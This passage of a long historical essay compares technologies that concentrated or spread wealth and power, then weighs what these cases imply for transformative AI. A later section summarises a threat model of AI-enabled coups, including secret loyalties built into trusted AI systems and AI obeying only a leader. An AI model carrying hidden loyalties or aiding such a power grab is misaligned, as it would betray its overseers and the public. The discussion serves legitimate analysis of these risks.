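The speed depends heavily on q. With a leak of 50%, the old owners keep about 6% after four rounds, but with a leak of 1%, they still have about half after 69 rounds. The formula also assumes that all wealth turns over in every round, whereas an estate can stay in one family for centuries.

Income figures support much of his argument. In Crafts's estimates, land rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860, while capital's share rose from 17.2% to 31.3%. Crafts describes this as a shift from the old rich to the new rich. Landowners' total rents still rose by roughly three quarters, because output grew about 4.5-fold over those ninety years. But the figures weaken Millidge's starting point, since other capital already earned almost as much as land in 1770.

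The aristocracy kept its wealth and political power long after it lost its lead in income. William Rubinstein found from probate and land records that more than half of Britain's richest men were landowners until about 1880. An official survey in the 1870s showed that some 7,000 families owned about four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Aristocrats filled most Cabinet posts for much of the nineteenth century, and a marquess was prime minister as late as 1902.

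Landowners' decline accelerated when railways and steamships brought cheap foreign grain to Britain and rents fell. Parliament introduced a new tax on inherited estates in 1894, and in 1911 it ended the House of Lords' power to permanently block most laws. Many families sold land after the First World War. Dilution, as the rest of the economy grew, can explain landowners' falling share of income, but their loss of political control also required voters and governments willing to challenge the Lords.

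Some landowners escaped without founding factories, because they already owned what industry needed. The dukes of Westminster became far richer because they owned a large part of central London, and the marquesses of Bute because they owned Welsh coal and built the docks at Cardiff.

The old elite's decline also did not spread wealth widely at first. Thomas Piketty estimates that the richest 1% owned more than half of Britain's private wealth in 1810 and nearly 70% a century later. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced rare surnames through probate records from 1858 onwards and estimated that the intergenerational transmission of wealth, β, was 0.70 to 0.75. That is higher than the 0.605 that Bowles and Fochesato report for plough farmers and herders, although surname studies tend to give higher values than comparisons of individual parents and children. Families whose ancestors were rich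 in 1858 were still richer than average five generations later.

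## Technologies that spread wealth or power, and what separates the cases

Historians write about the plough, the war horse, the gun and the power loom as causes of inequality because great wealth or conquest followed them. A list of such cases can help explain how a technology concentrates wealth or power, but it can't show how often technologies do so. A list of 20 inventions that increased domination would look the same whether they were two-thirds of 30 important inventions or 1% of 2,000.

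The list also can't show which features matter. Even if 15 of the 20 inventions were expensive, cost would explain nothing if 15 out of 20 inventions that spread power were just as expensive. Adding contrary cases makes it possible to compare features, but it doesn't show how often technologies concentrate power, because whoever adds the cases also picks them for their results. Researchers would have to list technologies before looking at their effects. The Seshat databank does something like this for 46 military technologies, but there is no agreed way to count technologies in general. Iron could count as one technology, or iron axes, swords and ploughshares could count as three.

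### Cheap iron after costly bronze

Bronze was expensive because it is made from copper and tin, and tin is rare. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe, in *The story of tools* (1944), argued that kings and nobles used bronze weapons to take control of land from people who had only stone axes and flint daggers. Farmers gained little from bronze. For the first 1,500 years of the Bronze Age, even Egyptians worked their fields with tools of wood, bone and stone.

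Iron ore, by contrast, is common, and villagers with enough firewood could smelt it in the slack winter season to make their own farm tools and weapons. Childe believed that iron "broke the monopoly of Bronze Age despots" and helped peoples who still held land in common to overthrow old states in Greece, Asia Minor and Palestine.

Childe did not think the change lasted. Assyria and other surviving states adopted iron for their own wars. Among the newcomers, military leaders took the largest shares of land and bought better weapons from expert smiths. After about 700 BCE, coined money made it easier for creditors to ruin small farmers. By 400 BCE, in his account, owners of slave-worked estates dominated the small states of Greece and Italy.

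Broadstreet's blog post *Blood and Iron* describes a statistical study that tests part of this idea with maps of the eastern Mediterranean from 1400 to 800 BCE. The researcher divided the region into squares and counted the polities in each. He or she treated an area as having adopted iron once iron had replaced 70 to 80% of its bronze weapons and tools. The number of polities in a square then more than doubled. The earlier arrival of bronze was associated with a fall of about 50% in that number.

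The timing weakens the case that iron destroyed the old empires. They shrank or collapsed from around 1200 BCE, but Assyria and Canaan reached the threshold for iron only in the ninth century BCE. Iron may instead have made large states harder to rebuild. The collapse could also have reduced inequality on its own. Scheidel (2021), in *Beyond technology and wages*, considers state collapse the most reliable leveller in history, because it removes the people who extract wealth from everyone else.

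Egypt further complicates the comparison. It adopted iron only around 600 BCE and had few rivals within its borders, but it also had little wood for smelting and a narrow valley that one ruler could control. The study adjusts for geography and climate, though this may not fully separate their effects from those of iron.

The maps also stop just before Assyria's largest conquests. By 671 BCE, Assyrian armies with iron weapons had invaded Egypt. This fits Turchin and colleagues' finding that iron and cavalry preceded larger states in the first millennium BCE. Cheap weapons may therefore have helped small communities for a few centuries and then equipped much bigger armies. A count of polities also does not measure inequality between households, since a small city-state can be as unequal as an empire.

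Archaeologists have also become more cautious about calling early iron a poor farmer's metal. Many of the first iron objects were ornaments or prestige blades. Villagers could find the ore, but plain iron is no harder than good bronze. Iron weapons had a clear advantage only after smiths learned to add carbon, and not every villager could make a good sword that way.

### Foot soldiers in Greece and early modern Europe

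Greek cities relied increasingly on hoplites, foot soldiers who fought in close ranks with spears and large shields. A hoplite's equipment was too expensive for the poor but cost much less than keeping a horse. Aristotle thought that more men gained a share in government as cities came to depend on hoplites. In fifth-century Athens, poorer citizens rowed the warships, and an anonymous critic of democracy conceded that this gave them a fair claim to political rights. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) describes his text as the earliest known statement of the link between military service and rights.

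The historian Hans van Wees doubts that hoplites were mostly modest farmers, because the Athenian property class that scholars usually identify with them seems to have owned a good deal of land. In Sparta, citizen hoplites ruled the helots, a much larger population of unfree farmers. Scheidel argues that mass military service in Greece and the Roman Republic helped to raise wages, which gave employers a strong reason to buy enslaved workers instead. Military service could thus strengthen poor citizens while making life worse for non-citizens.

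Massed infantry had similarly mixed results in late medieval Europe. Flemish townsmen on foot defeated French knights at Courtrai in 1302, and Swiss pikemen beat the Duke of Burgundy three times in 1476 and 1477. The Swiss cantons governed themselves, and a pike was cheap enough for a farmer to own. But kings soon hired Swiss pikemen and copied their tactics.

By the seventeenth century, infantry service gave most soldiers little political influence. According to Onorato and colleagues, recruiters usually took men poor enough to accept very low pay, and commanders kept them in the ranks with extremely severe punishments. About half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers were foreigners. In several battles late in the Thirty Years' War, foreigners made up more than four fifths of the forces under Swedish command. These men used much the same weapons as a self-governing militia, but they fought for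 a ruler who could replace them.

### Railways, mass armies and taxes on the rich

Before railways, a large army had to take most of its food from the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. A million soldiers who each eat a kilogram of food a day need 1,000 tonnes a day, which would fill 1,000 one-tonne wagons or a few trains.

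Onorato and colleagues tested how much this mattered with data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They used 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war, and estimated

army size = country's usual level + a(from 1789) + b(from 1859) + c(from 1970) + error

Each date in brackets equals 0 before that year and 1 afterwards. The French Revolution began in 1789, armies first made major use of railways in 1859, and effective cruise missiles became available around 1970. The estimate for a was close to zero, which counts against the common view that revolutionary nationalism created the mass army. The estimate for b was about 2 million soldiers, and the share of the population in the armed forces also rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. Army size and this share both fell after 1970.

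The figure of 2 million is an average for wars between 1859 and 1969, so the two world wars account for much of it. Telegraphs also spread in this period, rifles improved and populations grew. In a more direct test, Onorato and colleagues found that countries with more kilometres of railway mobilised more people, after adjusting for population and income. Other research suggests most governments that wanted large armies took control of existing railways rather than building more track, which makes it less likely that plans for large armies explain the link. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970.

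Large armies also changed who had to serve. Austria ended the main exemptions for the rich in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Japan during the 1880s. Britain and the United States introduced conscription during the First World War. Politicians on the left could then argue that if the state conscripted workers, it should also conscript wealth. Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, reports that Britain's top income tax rate rose from under 10% just before the war to 50% in 1919 and 97.5% in 1945. The top rate in the United States reached 94% in 1944.

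War also destroyed fortunes directly, through bombing, inflation and the loss of foreign investments. By one estimate, the First World War wiped out 59% of the wealth of Britain's 1,500 richest dynasties and 38% of the general population's wealth. Taxes and destruction happened together, so it is hard to say how much of the levelling came from ordinary people's importance as soldiers.

In Japan, conscription alone did not reduce inequality. By 1889, rich men could no longer buy their way out of service, but inequality of income and wealth kept rising until the late 1930s. It collapsed during and after the Second World War, when Japan lost a quarter of its physical capital and then went through major reforms. In Italy and Germany, fascist governments weakened workers' bargaining power, and income inequality rose again between the wars. Mass armies are therefore a mixed case, because they gave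 ordinary people a stronger claim on the rich but also let governments send millions of them to their deaths.

### Vaccines and clean water

Smallpox vaccination spread its benefits more widely than the method it replaced. In the eighteenth century, doctors protected people by deliberately infecting them with smallpox, which usually caused a mild case but sometimes killed. Many charged high fees and made patients rest for weeks. The economist Angus Deaton has suggested that medical advances like this earlier method help explain why English ducal families began to outlive the general population after about 1750.

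Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine, announced in 1798, used cowpox, a much milder disease. It was safer than inoculation with smallpox itself, and it was cheap because a vaccinator could take material from one person's arm and put it into the next person's. Starting in 1803, a Spanish expedition carried the vaccine to the Americas this way, through a chain of orphan boys. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

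Infection also gives the rich a reason to protect the poor. If each sick person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/R

With an R of 5, the threshold is 80%, so a rich minority can't reach it by vaccinating only its own children. Dirty water creates a similar problem. The economic historian Werner Troesken found that even segregated cities in the American South often extended water mains and sewers to Black residents, partly because white residents feared catching diseases from them.

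These technologies helped poor people without depending on them as soldiers or workers, but they improved survival rather than spreading wealth or power. A vaccine can save every child in a village without changing the village's Gini coefficient. Vaccination also involved coercion. England made it compulsory for infants in 1853, and magistrates fined and sometimes jailed parents who refused, until an 1898 law allowed them to object.

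### Inequality in Europe without a new technology

If inequality rises and falls for other reasons, some technologies will appear to have caused changes that would have happened anyway. Alfani reviews estimates based largely on tax records and finds that in the parts of western Europe with good data, wealth inequality rose almost continuously from the mid-fifteenth century to 1914. More limited Italian evidence suggests that it also rose from about 1300 until the Black Death. Inequality was therefore rising long before factories existed, and in many places it rose during periods without economic growth.

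The Black Death, which killed about half of Europe's population after 1347, interrupted this rise. Surviving workers could demand higher wages, and many heirs sold land they couldn't use. The Gini coefficient for wealth in Italy fell from just over 0.7 to about 0.62. In Toulouse, it fell from 0.75 in 1335 to 0.61 in 1398.

A later plague, in 1630, killed about 35% of the people in northern Italy, but wealth inequality kept rising. Rich families had learned to protect their estates with entails, which required them to leave most of the property to one heir instead of dividing it among their children. Wages didn't rise, because merchants moved money from manufacturing into land.

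Germany is the main exception to the long rise in inequality. Its wealth Gini fell from almost 0.68 around 1600 to 0.62 in 1650 and 0.59 in 1700. Germany had suffered plague and the Thirty Years' War. Alfani and his co-authors compared it with the Savoyard state in north-western Italy, which had similar plagues but much less fighting, and attributed most of the fall to war.

Most earlier wars had the opposite effect, because governments paid for them with taxes that fell hardest on the poor. For example, if one household earns 100 and another earns 20, their Gini coefficient is 0.33. If the richer household pays a tenth of its income in tax and the poorer one pays a fifth, the Gini rises to 0.35. Technology may have contributed indirectly, since rulers needed some of this money for guns and fortresses. But the long rise in inequality doesn't follow the arrival of any single invention, and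 it happened across regions that adopted printing and gunpowder at different speeds.

Scheidel uses the Black Death to argue that political power can determine who benefits from a shock. Workers' incomes rose in parts of western Europe, but landlords in central and eastern Europe restricted workers' movement and imposed serfdom. Egypt's rulers used violence to keep peasants paying the old rents. Spanish colonists in Mexico also held down wages after sixteenth-century epidemics, and pay rose sharply once they relaxed their controls in the seventeenth century.

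Scheidel's modern example is Russia, which continued to industrialise after the revolution of 1917. Income inequality was high under the tsars, much lower under communism and very high after 1991. Technology alone can't explain those changes. Low income inequality under communism didn't mean there was little domination, however, since party officials could imprison people without being much richer than them. Scheidel thinks technology creates opportunities for greater and more durable inequality, and institutions affect whether people can use them.

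### Official salaries in imperial China

The Chinese record is longer but covers only part of society. In *Long-term wage inequality in imperial China*, Wu, Tong and Zhou (2025) collected 25 official salary tables from 202 BCE to 1906 CE, six years before the empire ended. Governments had paid officials in grain, cloth, land, labour, silver and paper money, so the researchers converted each salary into its equivalent in rice. The ratios below come from their figures.

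| Year | Highest official to peasant | Seventh-rank official to peasant | Highest to lowest official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 BCE | 144 | 14 | 38 |
| 550 CE | 339 | 25 | 28 |
| 788 | 369 | 72 | 11 |
| 1056 | 556 | 41 | 30 |
| 1371 | 97 | 9 | 15 |
| 1644 | 28 | 5 | 11 |
| 1906 | 78 | 19 | 6 |

The pay of county governors, who usually held the seventh rank in later dynasties, rose relative to a peasant's until the Tang dynasty (618–907) and then generally fell, with a partial recovery under the last dynasty, the Qing. For the highest officials, relative pay peaked later, in the eleventh century. Pay differences among officials tended to shrink over the two millennia, though not steadily.

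Wu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to better farming, whose gains went to the upper class. They attribute the fall to politics, arguing that competitive examinations weakened officials' bargaining power by giving emperors more candidates to choose from, and that wars left less money for salaries. These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them, because its statistical models only track how the ratios changed over time.

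Wu and colleagues also assume that a peasant earned 30 units of rice before the late sixth century and 37 afterwards, so nearly all the change in the ratios comes from officials' pay. If Tang peasants earned 60 units, the ratio of 72 for seventh-rank officials in 788 would fall to 44. The data leave out the emperor, most landlords and merchants, and bribes. Corruption seems to have been worse under the last two dynasties, so some of officials' income may have shifted from recorded pay to unrecorded sources.

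Even so, the salary gap fell during centuries when China widely used printing and gunpowder. Neither technology prevented a long decline in the official salaries the state paid. It is harder to say whether overall wealth became more equal, because officials whose salaries fell could still gain land.

### Comparing the cases

The table's last column gives the approximate length of the unequal period, or of the change towards equality where that is clearer. In the first seven cases, a technology helped to increase inequality or domination; the last four are contrary cases.

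| Technology | Cost to own | Could rivals copy it? | Ordinary people's labour | Needed them as soldiers? | Made taxing easier? | Could losers leave? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ox plough | High | Yes, over centuries | Saved tilling, but needed harvesters | No | Somewhat | Seldom near cities | About 3,000 years or more in western Eurasia |
| Cereals and written accounts | Low for grain, high for scribes | Yes, over centuries | Needed | Sometimes | Greatly | Seldom in river valleys | Thousands of years |
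| Chariots and cavalry in Eurasia | High for farmers, low for herders | Slowly where pasture was scarce | Little change | Yes on the steppe, seldom elsewhere | Somewhat, through tribute | Seldom | Over 2,000 years, with breaks |
| Horses on the Great Plains | Moderate | Within decades, if winters allowed | Needed herders and hide workers | Yes | No | Some did | About 100 to 150 years |
| Horses in West Africa | High | Slowly, and not in forests | Needed captives | Few | Somewhat | Sometimes | Several centuries |
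| Guns and armed ships | High | Within decades in Japan, slower elsewhere | Needed | Yes, as local allies | Somewhat | Seldom | About 300 years in Mexico and Peru |
| Power looms | High | Within decades, by other firms | Replaced weavers | No | Little | Few other jobs at first | Decades for wages, over a century for wealth |
| Iron | Low near ore and wood | Yes, over centuries | Needed | Yes | Little | Varied | A few centuries of smaller states |
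| Massed infantry | Low to moderate | Within decades | Little change | Yes | Little | Varied | Centuries for some citizens, never for the enslaved |
| Railways and mass armies | Very high | Within decades | Needed | Yes | Somewhat | Seldom in wartime | About 60 years of falling inequality after 1914 |
| Vaccines and clean water | Low per person | Years for vaccines, decades for waterworks | Little change | No | Little | Seldom | Perhaps a century before the poor caught up |

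The technologies that spread wealth or power were generally cheaper than those that concentrated it. A farming community could obtain iron, pikes or vaccines much more easily than a chariot or a cotton mill. Cereals are an exception, since almost any farmer could grow them, but they helped rulers because the harvest was easy to take. Railways are the opposite exception. No ordinary household could own one, but governments that used them for war came to depend on millions of ordinary people.

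Ordinary soldiers were also needed in three of the four contrary cases. This need seems to help the soldiers more than anyone else. Most Comanche men could fight on horseback, and they shared in the profits of raiding while their neighbours lost horses, land and relatives. Pizarro's local allies were essential to his victory but ended up under Spanish rule. Military service improved people's position mainly when they could vote, refuse to serve, or keep their weapons afterwards.

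The chance to leave matters most in the farming cases. Carpathian farmers had ploughs and room to move, and their houses stayed fairly equal. Pueblo farmers had no ploughs, but inequality rose as they ran out of good land. The chance to leave explains less about industry, because a handloom weaver could legally leave the trade and still find no better job.

Three of the features do little to separate the groups. Rival groups on the Plains adopted horses within decades, which led to more raiding. Rulers and employers needed labour in many of the worst cases, which gave them a reason to enslave people or tie them to the land. Taxable harvests supported the first states, but governments also needed detailed records of income to tax the rich heavily after 1914.

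With only 11 cases, some of these patterns could be accidental. If the cases were independent and a coin toss decided whether each one had each of the six features, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one feature would sort the two groups with no more than two exceptions. The entries also depend on judgement, and another historian might change several of them.

The cases were not independent either. Ploughs, cereals, writing, chariots and iron spread through overlapping networks in western Asia, often with the help of the same states. Cavalry armies used iron weapons, and Europeans brought horses and guns to the Americas together. Railways and power looms both came from industrial Britain. The eleven rows therefore provide less evidence than eleven independent cases would, and the comparison is more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them.

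## What the historical cases are used to argue about transformative AI

Many forecasts about AI rest on ten or fewer precedents, and writers disagree even about whether AI will increase or reduce inequality. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) expected AI to shift the balance of power but found it unclear whether societies would become more or less equal. Economic growth from AI could lift many people out of poverty, but AI could also give those with access to the most capable systems far more influence than everyone else.

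### Two revolutions as a base rate

Forecasters who know little about a case often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. Some people use the agricultural and industrial revolutions this way to predict the effects of AI. They argue that these were the largest technological changes in history, and that both harmed most of the people who lived through them, even though later generations benefited. They conclude that if AI brings a change of the same size, it will probably harm most people at first too.

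The claim about harm is less certain than it sounds. The first farmers were generally shorter than foragers, but nobody knows how much sicker they were. According to the Santa Fe Institute, wealth inequality did not rise sharply until about 5,000 years or more after farming began. In Britain, all the main estimates show some growth in real wages between 1780 and 1840. Many people were clearly worse off, including handloom weavers, child mill workers and families in the most crowded towns, but historians have not shown that they were a majority.

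Two cases also can't support a precise forecast. One standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of another harmful result as

(harmful cases + 1) / (all cases + 2)

With two harmful cases out of two, the formula gives 75%. Adding two changes that helped most people fairly quickly, such as vaccination and electricity, would lower it to 50%. The formula also assumes that nobody picked the cases for their results, but the idea for the argument came from these two revolutions.

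Longer lists can have the same problem. For a version of the argument that circulated online in 2026, the author asked ChatGPT to name the five largest technological transformations, and it added writing, iron and electronic communication to the two revolutions. When the author asked about their near-term effects, ChatGPT listed benefits. The author then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most people at first, and ChatGPT supplied one for all five. The author admitted that this last question was leading. The answers show that someone can make such a case for almost any technology, not that the case is right.

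Some readers replied that electricity and telephones quickly helped the people who got them and did little harm to those who had to wait. They added that cities had been deadly since Roman times and that poor children had always worked, so factories didn't create these problems. The author answered that electrification was a smaller change than industrialisation, and conceded that vaccines and sanitation were good from the start. On this view, technologies that help people directly cause little harm, while those that change production or coordination benefit the already powerful first. Cheap iron is a possible exception, since it changed both farming and war but may have helped small communities for several centuries.

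The same approach produces a guess about how long the harm would last. If farming made life worse for 10,000 years and industry for 100, the bad period shrank by a factor of 100, and another such reduction would give AI a bad period of one year. But two cases are weak evidence for a trend, and the result depends heavily on the estimates. If the bad periods lasted 6,000 and 150 years, the next would last almost four. It is also unclear whether AI belongs in this sequence. If it turns out to be more like the arrival of a new intelligent species than a new tool, neither revolution is a good guide.

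The base rate does support the more modest point that people who expect AI to go well because technology has improved life in the long run overlook those it made worse off in the meantime, sometimes for the rest of their lives.

### Whether rulers share power only with people they need

A more detailed argument is that rulers share power because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives ordinary people something to bargain with. If AI could do most of that work, governments and companies would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or represented.

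*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument without assuming that any AI system plots to take over. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people influence the economy and the state by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because neither works without them. They think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money to spend.

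Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI then raises output to 300, but labour's share falls to 20%. Workers still receive 60 units, while everyone else's income rises from 40 to 240. Kulveit and colleagues call an outcome like this relative disempowerment, because people can live as well as before while losing influence over what the economy produces. If AI-run businesses also bid up the price of land and energy, the same 60 units might no longer cover basic needs. If Millidge is right about the landed aristocracy, owning capital might not protect people for long either.

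Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that pressures in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

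They also expect AI to weaken the check that soldiers and police place on governments. Rulers can't safely mistreat the groups their soldiers come from, and soldiers can refuse orders. In February 1917, the tsar ordered troops in Petrograd to suppress crowds, but the troops joined the crowds instead, and the monarchy fell within days. This check often fails, as it did when cavalry charged the crowd in Manchester in 1819, but autonomous weapons might remove it altogether.

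Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, discusses the most sudden version of this danger in *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, a 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs many people to cooperate. In work with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Davidson describes three ways that AI could reduce this need. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust. A small group could also keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

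The historical premise needs qualification. 80,000 Hours introduces the episode by saying that the Industrial Revolution allowed democracies to flourish for the first time, because nations needed educated and empowered citizens. Athens and the Swiss cantons had forms of citizen government long before factories, though they excluded many people. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had modern industry and millions of educated workers but were not democracies.

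Some rulers have also treated people more harshly because they needed them. Landlords in eastern Europe imposed serfdom when workers became scarce after the Black Death. West African cavalry states raided for captives. Being needed helped people mainly when they could withhold what rulers needed. A ruler who needed nobody's labour would have no reason to enslave people, but he would also have one less reason to keep them alive.

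Public education is another awkward example. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan's work when they describe it as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. But Paglayan found that unrest often led governments to expand schooling, which suggests that they wanted obedience at least as much as productive workers. If so, AI could affect schooling by making revolts less frightening to governments, even before it replaced many workers.

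Recent history is a partial test of the military part of the argument. The great powers' armies shrank after 1970, yet dozens of countries became democracies between the mid-1970s and mid-1990s. Retired people in rich democracies neither fight nor earn wages, but governments still pay them pensions, partly because they vote. These examples show that people can keep political power after rulers stop needing them in one respect. But rulers have never stopped needing almost everyone in every respect, so we have no historical evidence of what would happen then.

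### Lessons from oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) looks for the closest thing to such a test in rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. A government that can sell oil has less need to educate people and tax their earnings. Economists and political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the poor results that often follow.

The Intelligence Curse uses research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog to compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue this is because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt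 buy support with welfare. The Intelligence Curse warns that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove this threat.

Norway avoided the curse in another way. It was a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which The Intelligence Curse also cites, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for people who already live in democracies. However, most Norwegians still had ordinary jobs and paid taxes, so their government still depended on them.

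Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. If the share of revenue from corporate taxes rose towards the share that resource-rich states get from oil or mining, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. In 2022, that share was 11.5% in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich economies. The measure has limits, though. By their own figures, oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's, yet the two governments treat their citizens very differently.

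Scholars also dispute how far oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that, over long periods, governments did not generally become more authoritarian as their resource income rose. Michael Ross and other researchers replied that the harm appeared mainly after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. This matters for AI because it suggests that the political effect of such income depends on whether it goes to the state, private companies or the public.

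### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In his view, the paper describes a society that moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, even though new technologies have usually provoked conflict.

Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise lead to strikes, new laws or unrest before AI has replaced many workers. He calls this kind of break a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress would abruptly transform society.

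Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and organise against it, and answer that the same process would weaken their ability to organise. History gives some support to both sides. Lancashire crowds smashed power looms, but the looms spread anyway. Later campaigns did win limits on child labour and working hours, but by then more workers could vote, and employers still needed them. Jedlička is right that resistance makes the future harder to predict, but that doesn't mean the people resisting would win.

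### Ownership and the direction of technology

Samuel Bowles, who traced lasting inequality to the ox-drawn plough, says in the Santa Fe Institute's article on his research that AI could raise inequality again. He considers the outcome a political question that depends on whether economic elites can concentrate their political power further and gain more control over labour-saving technology.

Acemoglu and Johnson make the fullest case for this view in *Power and Progress* (2023). They criticise what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages will rise whenever technology makes businesses more productive. They argue that wages also depend, as they did with the power loom, on whether employers need more workers and whether workers can bargain.

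Medieval mills are one of their examples. Watermills and windmills could do work that had taken people many hours, but lords and monasteries often owned them and made peasants pay to use them. In 1191, a clergyman named Herbert built a windmill on his own land near Bury St Edmunds in England, saying that the wind should be free to everyone. The local abbot ordered it destroyed, and Herbert took it down himself.

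The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, had much worse effects. After Eli Whitney patented it in 1794, planters in the US South could profitably grow cotton across a far larger area. The gin reduced the labour needed to remove seeds but greatly increased the demand for people to plant and pick cotton. Enslaved people did not benefit from this demand because they could not bargain or leave. Their number in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

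Acemoglu and Johnson contrast these cases with the decades after the Second World War, when wages in the United States and western Europe rose quickly at most levels of income. They credit this growth to new tasks in factories and offices, strong unions and government policy. They propose using taxes, subsidies and competition law to encourage AI that helps workers do more, and giving workers a say in how employers use it.

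The strongest evidence that political choices shaped these outcomes is that similar shocks, such as the Black Death, had different results under different rulers. But a society can't choose the way a person can. Each farmer who bought an ox team decided only for his own household, and nobody chose to make land scarce. Rulers who didn't buy expensive guns might have lost their territory to neighbours who did. A country that restricts AI to protect its workers could face similar pressure unless its rivals agree to do the same.

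Another difficulty, which Clarke and Whittlestone describe as the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can change a technology most easily when it is new, before they can see what it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing course is slow and expensive. In the 1780s, a minister who wanted to protect weavers would have had little reason to worry about cotton machinery, since cheap yarn was about to bring them their best years. Forty years later, the power loom was destroying their trade. Officials are also at a disadvantage because technology companies know more about their own products and can pay higher salaries.

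The proposal to steer AI towards new tasks also depends on people remaining better, or at least cheaper, than AI at some of those tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could differ from earlier machines because it might do the new jobs too. In that case, wages could no longer spread the gains, and who owns the technology, which is Bowles's question, would matter more than what kind of work it creates.

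### Slow diffusion and eventual control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect slower change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the time people and organisations take to adopt those products. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

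About 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, and a few people or governments could gain power from AI long before most businesses reorganise around it.

Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it does not determine who gains. Ox ploughs spread over centuries, and the inequality that followed in western Eurasia lasted for thousands of years. Power looms took over British cotton weaving in about thirty years. Parliament had time to protect the handloom weavers but chose not to.

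In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) lists disruptive events including writing, printing, the Black Death, industrialisation, nuclear weapons and the internet, and concludes that all of them eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. He therefore expects societies to manage AI's typical effects, although he accepts that it could cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on who did the governing. Makrehchi's list also includes the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages, which he says states and markets absorbed. Mexico did become governable after 1521, but under Spanish rule. The record also looks good partly because of survivorship bias, since nobody would be here to list a technology that had ended civilisation.

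Makrehchi's five tests for whether AI is breaking with the past are more useful, because they could prove him wrong:

- **Forecasts:** Do simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform?
- **Self-improvement:** Are AI systems improving their own training or deployment without human oversight?
- **Control:** Do audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than it grows?
- **Resources:** Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
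- **Adaptation:** Can law, schools and the job market adjust within years, or do events overwhelm them within months?

An AI transition could fail the last test even if it were as slow as industrialisation, because Britain needed decades to build sewers, provide schools for most children and extend the vote.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misunderstand AI when they imagine it as an intelligent being. It compares large AI models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have produced. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but leaves out most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses a huge body of human writing into a form people can search and rearrange.

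This comparison also gives reason for concern, because officials in Mesopotamia developed writing to track grain and labour. Farrell and colleagues warn that centralised ownership of large models could let the owners keep the benefits at other people's expense, including the people whose writing the models were trained on. They also point out that libel laws, peer review, bank deposit insurance and financial regulators limited the harm from earlier systems only because people worked for a long time to create them. Their article therefore supports the argument for political choice at least as much as it supports optimism.

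"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", published in March 2025, argued that large models were no more like intelligent agents than library catalogues are. Since then, developers have increasingly built these models into systems that plan, use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Comparing these models to writing still helps explain where their knowledge comes from, but it is a weaker guide to what such systems might do.

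### Who controls AI now

The features that helped to separate the historical cases can also describe AI, though some of the entries concern what developers hope to build.

| Feature | AI in 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to own | Very high to train a leading model, low to use one | Spreads use but concentrates control |
| Could rivals copy it? | Often within months, if they have enough computing power | Makes a lasting monopoly harder |
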